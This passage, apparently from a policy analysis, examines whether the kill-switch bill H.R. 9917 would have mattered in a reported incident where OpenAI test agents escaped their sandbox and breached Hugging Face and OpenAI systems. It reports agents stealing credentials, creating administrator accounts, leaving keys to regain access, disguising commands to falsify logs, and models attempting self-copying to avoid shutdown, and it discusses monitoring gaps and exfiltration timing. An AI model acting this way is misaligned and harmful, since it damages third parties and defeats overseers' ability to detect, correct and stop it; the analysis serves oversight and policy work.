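| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the main model and related versions, including one that it had missed |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own security telemetry. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last hostile action to 14:14 on July 13, after the company's security team had cut network access. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons they could not determine. Neither account reports that OpenAI deliberately stopped it.

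The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Their remit did not include detection or containment, so the account of both comes from OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent the June 27 decision, because it makes the company look bad.

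### Whether H.R. 9917 would have applied

The bill probably would not have applied to the breach under the July 13 text from the U.S. Congress, because its definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, where the breach began. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* also concludes that the breach probably would not have triggered the bill's emergency power. Lieu's office, however, says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach.

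A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was still running and scoring the tests while the agents attacked Hugging Face. Congress could settle the question by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment and harm nobody outside it.

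The bill also may not cover the main model, which OpenAI built for internal research and never intended to release. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering systems offered to third parties. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but Greenblatt's short summary of the joint findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to that model.

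The bill might have applied to the warning signs in May, because the agents had escaped restrictions on their internet access and were in training, which may not count as "structured testing". It is doubtful that the bill covers unreleased models or that the team's knowledge counted as the company's, but if both were true, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the breach.

Shorter deadlines would have helped only if the law covered tests. If OpenAI had been required to report the compromise it found on July 5, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 7, the day testing resumed, and a 72-hour deadline on July 8. The 15-day deadline in H.R. 9917 would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

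### Whether telemetry would have revealed it sooner

OpenAI had plenty of telemetry but had not been monitoring it closely enough. Investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the message board. OpenAI already used automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

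That estimate is plausible but probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they now look for behaviour that nobody had in mind in July. The outside investigators did not check the claim. An alert also does not help if staff misjudge it, as they did on June 27. That alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, and responders correctly traced it to the test but let the test continue.

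Agents also tried to falsify the records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised which command it was running. These were small experiments, and OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Even so, a logging law should require records that the agent cannot alter, such as the network's connection log, so that investigators can compare them with the transcript.

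A duty only to keep logs would therefore have changed little in July. H.R. 9917 does not require developers to monitor agents during internal tests or to send serious alerts to someone with the authority to stop the agents, either of which could have made a large difference. This case better supports the Stop Rogue AI Act's approach of monitoring agents on the networks where they operate, because the victim's telemetry detected the incident before the developer's did.

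### Whether a switch would have limited the harm

The time an agent has to do damage is the sum of three delays:

time at large = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop.

The agents first extracted protected data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI's alert came about 199 hours later, at 12:03 on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after that. The wait for the alert was therefore about 36 times as long as the time staff then took to decide to stop the tests and begin doing so.

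| Change to the events | Likely effect on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| The alert still comes on July 19, but the switch works instantly | None, because the attack ended on July 13 |
| An alert comes when the agents first extract data, and staff respond as slowly as on July 19 | Tests begin to stop at 10:12 on July 11, about six hours before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
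| Staff stop the tests on June 27 and find the underlying fault before restarting | The breach probably does not happen in July |

In the middle row, the agents would already have obtained some of Hugging Face's passwords and keys but would have had much less time to use them. The outcome in the last row depends on the company using the pause well. OpenAI stopped the affected service on July 5 but resumed testing two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

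A faster switch would have made more difference to OpenAI's own systems. Agents were attacking those systems when the alert came on July 19. More than two and a half hours later, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff would have had to pause the agents' activity by 12:33.

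### Whether OpenAI could already stop the model

OpenAI could stop the tests without a new law, and by July 20 it had blocked anyone from starting more. It had less complete control over the model itself. The company reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by July 23, but six days later it found another version still in use. A shutdown drill should find forgotten copies like this one. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company, which suggests that it lacked a single reliable way to do so in July.

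The events therefore give some support to a shutdown duty. A legal requirement to list every copy and practise stopping them might have saved days of containment work. But it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack there was over by then.

Lieu's office also claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension is a useful comparison because Anthropic had a working switch and the government made the company use it.

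| Question | Compromise of OpenAI's service, June | Breach of Hugging Face, July | Suspension of Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would H.R. 9917 have applied? | Probably not, because it happened in a test | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably not, because there was no clear covered incident |
| Would telemetry have revealed the problem sooner? | It did so by the next day | Yes, if OpenAI had monitored the test | Unclear; outside researchers found the flaw |
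| Would a switch have limited the harm? | Yes, if staff had chosen to use it | Only with earlier detection | There was no publicly known harm to limit |
| Could the company already stop? | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Despite this comparison, the switch has some use. Anthropic could comply quickly in June because it controlled the servers and had a working procedure. A developer without such a procedure might take days. But neither company's main problem that summer was the lack of a way to stop its model.

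### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The claim that slow detection was the limiting factor is therefore right about the breach itself, but it leaves out the weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly emphasizes the response. A team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not see its significance, a problem that better sensors would not have fixed.

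For an incident like this one, a duty to monitor and escalate is more useful than a duty to maintain a switch. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible model for legislation because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. But if a monitor produced ten severe alerts a day and staff could not resolve one of them in time, they would have to pause some activity every day. That is tolerable for an internal test, where the company loses only some computing time, but it would be a serious problem for a service that hospitals depend on. The rule therefore best suits internal tests, which H.R. 9917 excludes.

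OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the delay of waiting for a human decision. This is reasonable for a sandbox, as long as the automatic system can stop only that sandbox. Otherwise, an agent that could trigger false alarms elsewhere might shut down other people's work.

Monitoring may also become less effective. In July the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A more capable model might reveal less. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal view, but it is a good reason to keep a reliable switch and not depend entirely on monitors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports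 that researchers also expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable.

Incident reports work too slowly to stop an attack in progress, but they could help companies recognise that their incidents are connected. By July 16 Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected their investigations on July 20, when they realised they were looking at some of the same stolen credentials. An agency that received confidential reports from both might have made the connection earlier.

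Reports could also show which failures are common. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The outsiders in the July investigation could not examine why OpenAI failed to act sooner, which supports that proposal. H.R. 9917 would not require an independent investigation of any incident.

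### What the voluntary pauses show

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded, for its latest models intended for release. On August 26 its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company said that work on safeguards had caused significant cost and delays. Anthropic also voluntarily paused some work in 2026. Leading developers can therefore stop valuable work without a government order. H.R. 9917 might not have required OpenAI's pause, because the bill's list of required actions does not mention training.

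However, OpenAI paused after the harm had occurred and after Hugging Face had made its own breach public. No one can know whether OpenAI would have paused for as long if Hugging Face had kept quiet. OpenAI also decided what to stop and how much evidence it needed before restarting. A developer with less money, or one close to overtaking a rival, might well choose a shorter pause.

Voluntary pauses are therefore weak evidence against a law. They show that the companies that paused could comply, but a legal duty matters most for a company that wouldn't pause voluntarily. They also suggest that a law should set conditions for restarting, such as an outside check that the company has found and repaired the fault. The best argument for such conditions is OpenAI's experience between July 5 and July 8, when it repaired one weakness and agents soon found others.

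### Whether the minimum would become a ceiling

OpenAI's new practices go well beyond H.R. 9917, so they are a useful test of Thierer's warning that companies would settle for a "false baseline of safety". The company now requires monitors on all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it can page staff at any hour. The bill requires no such monitoring and sets no time limit for a shutdown.

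If the bill became law, OpenAI's managers might ask why they should pay for precautions that Congress did not consider necessary. The danger is greater if courts or customers treat compliance as proof of safety. But there was no federal minimum when the July breach happened, and OpenAI had not extended the protections it used for paying customers to all its internal tests. Competition on safety had not closed that gap, because customers had little reason to ask about tests they could not see.

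A minimum standard would require companies below it to improve, but companies already above it may start doing less. Which effect is larger depends on how Congress writes the standard. If the law lists required features, companies may install them and do nothing more. Complying in name only is harder if the law requires a measured result. For example, an inspector could start a harmless unauthorised job without warning and record how long the company took to notice and stop it. Publishing the times would give companies a reason to beat the minimum, although the details of each test would have to stay confidential.

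### After a model has been copied

A kill switch is least useful once a model is running on someone else's machines. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried this to avoid being shut down. These attempts show why a shutdown has to be quick, although attempts in a test do not establish that a model could survive for long elsewhere.

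An agent sending out a 2-terabyte file of weights at one gigabit per second would need about 4 hours and 27 minutes to finish. On July 19, OpenAI took longer than that to begin stopping its tests, so an equally slow response would come too late. Telemetry on network traffic could reveal the transfer before it finished, and a shutdown after 30 minutes would limit the loss to 225 gigabytes, about 11 percent of the file, which would not be a working model. A faster connection would shorten the time available, so developers should also limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

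Stopping the original still helps somewhat once a complete copy exists elsewhere. The agents lose the developer's chips, which may be most of their computing power, and defenders can study the preserved weights to learn what the copy is likely to do. The copy needs suitable hardware, which outsiders can cut off only if it is rented.

The July incident shows that even a model that stays on its developer's servers can leave problems behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in an internal service, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 places where they had exchanged messages. A shutdown plan that only stopped the first model would have left the keys, code, accounts and message locations in place.
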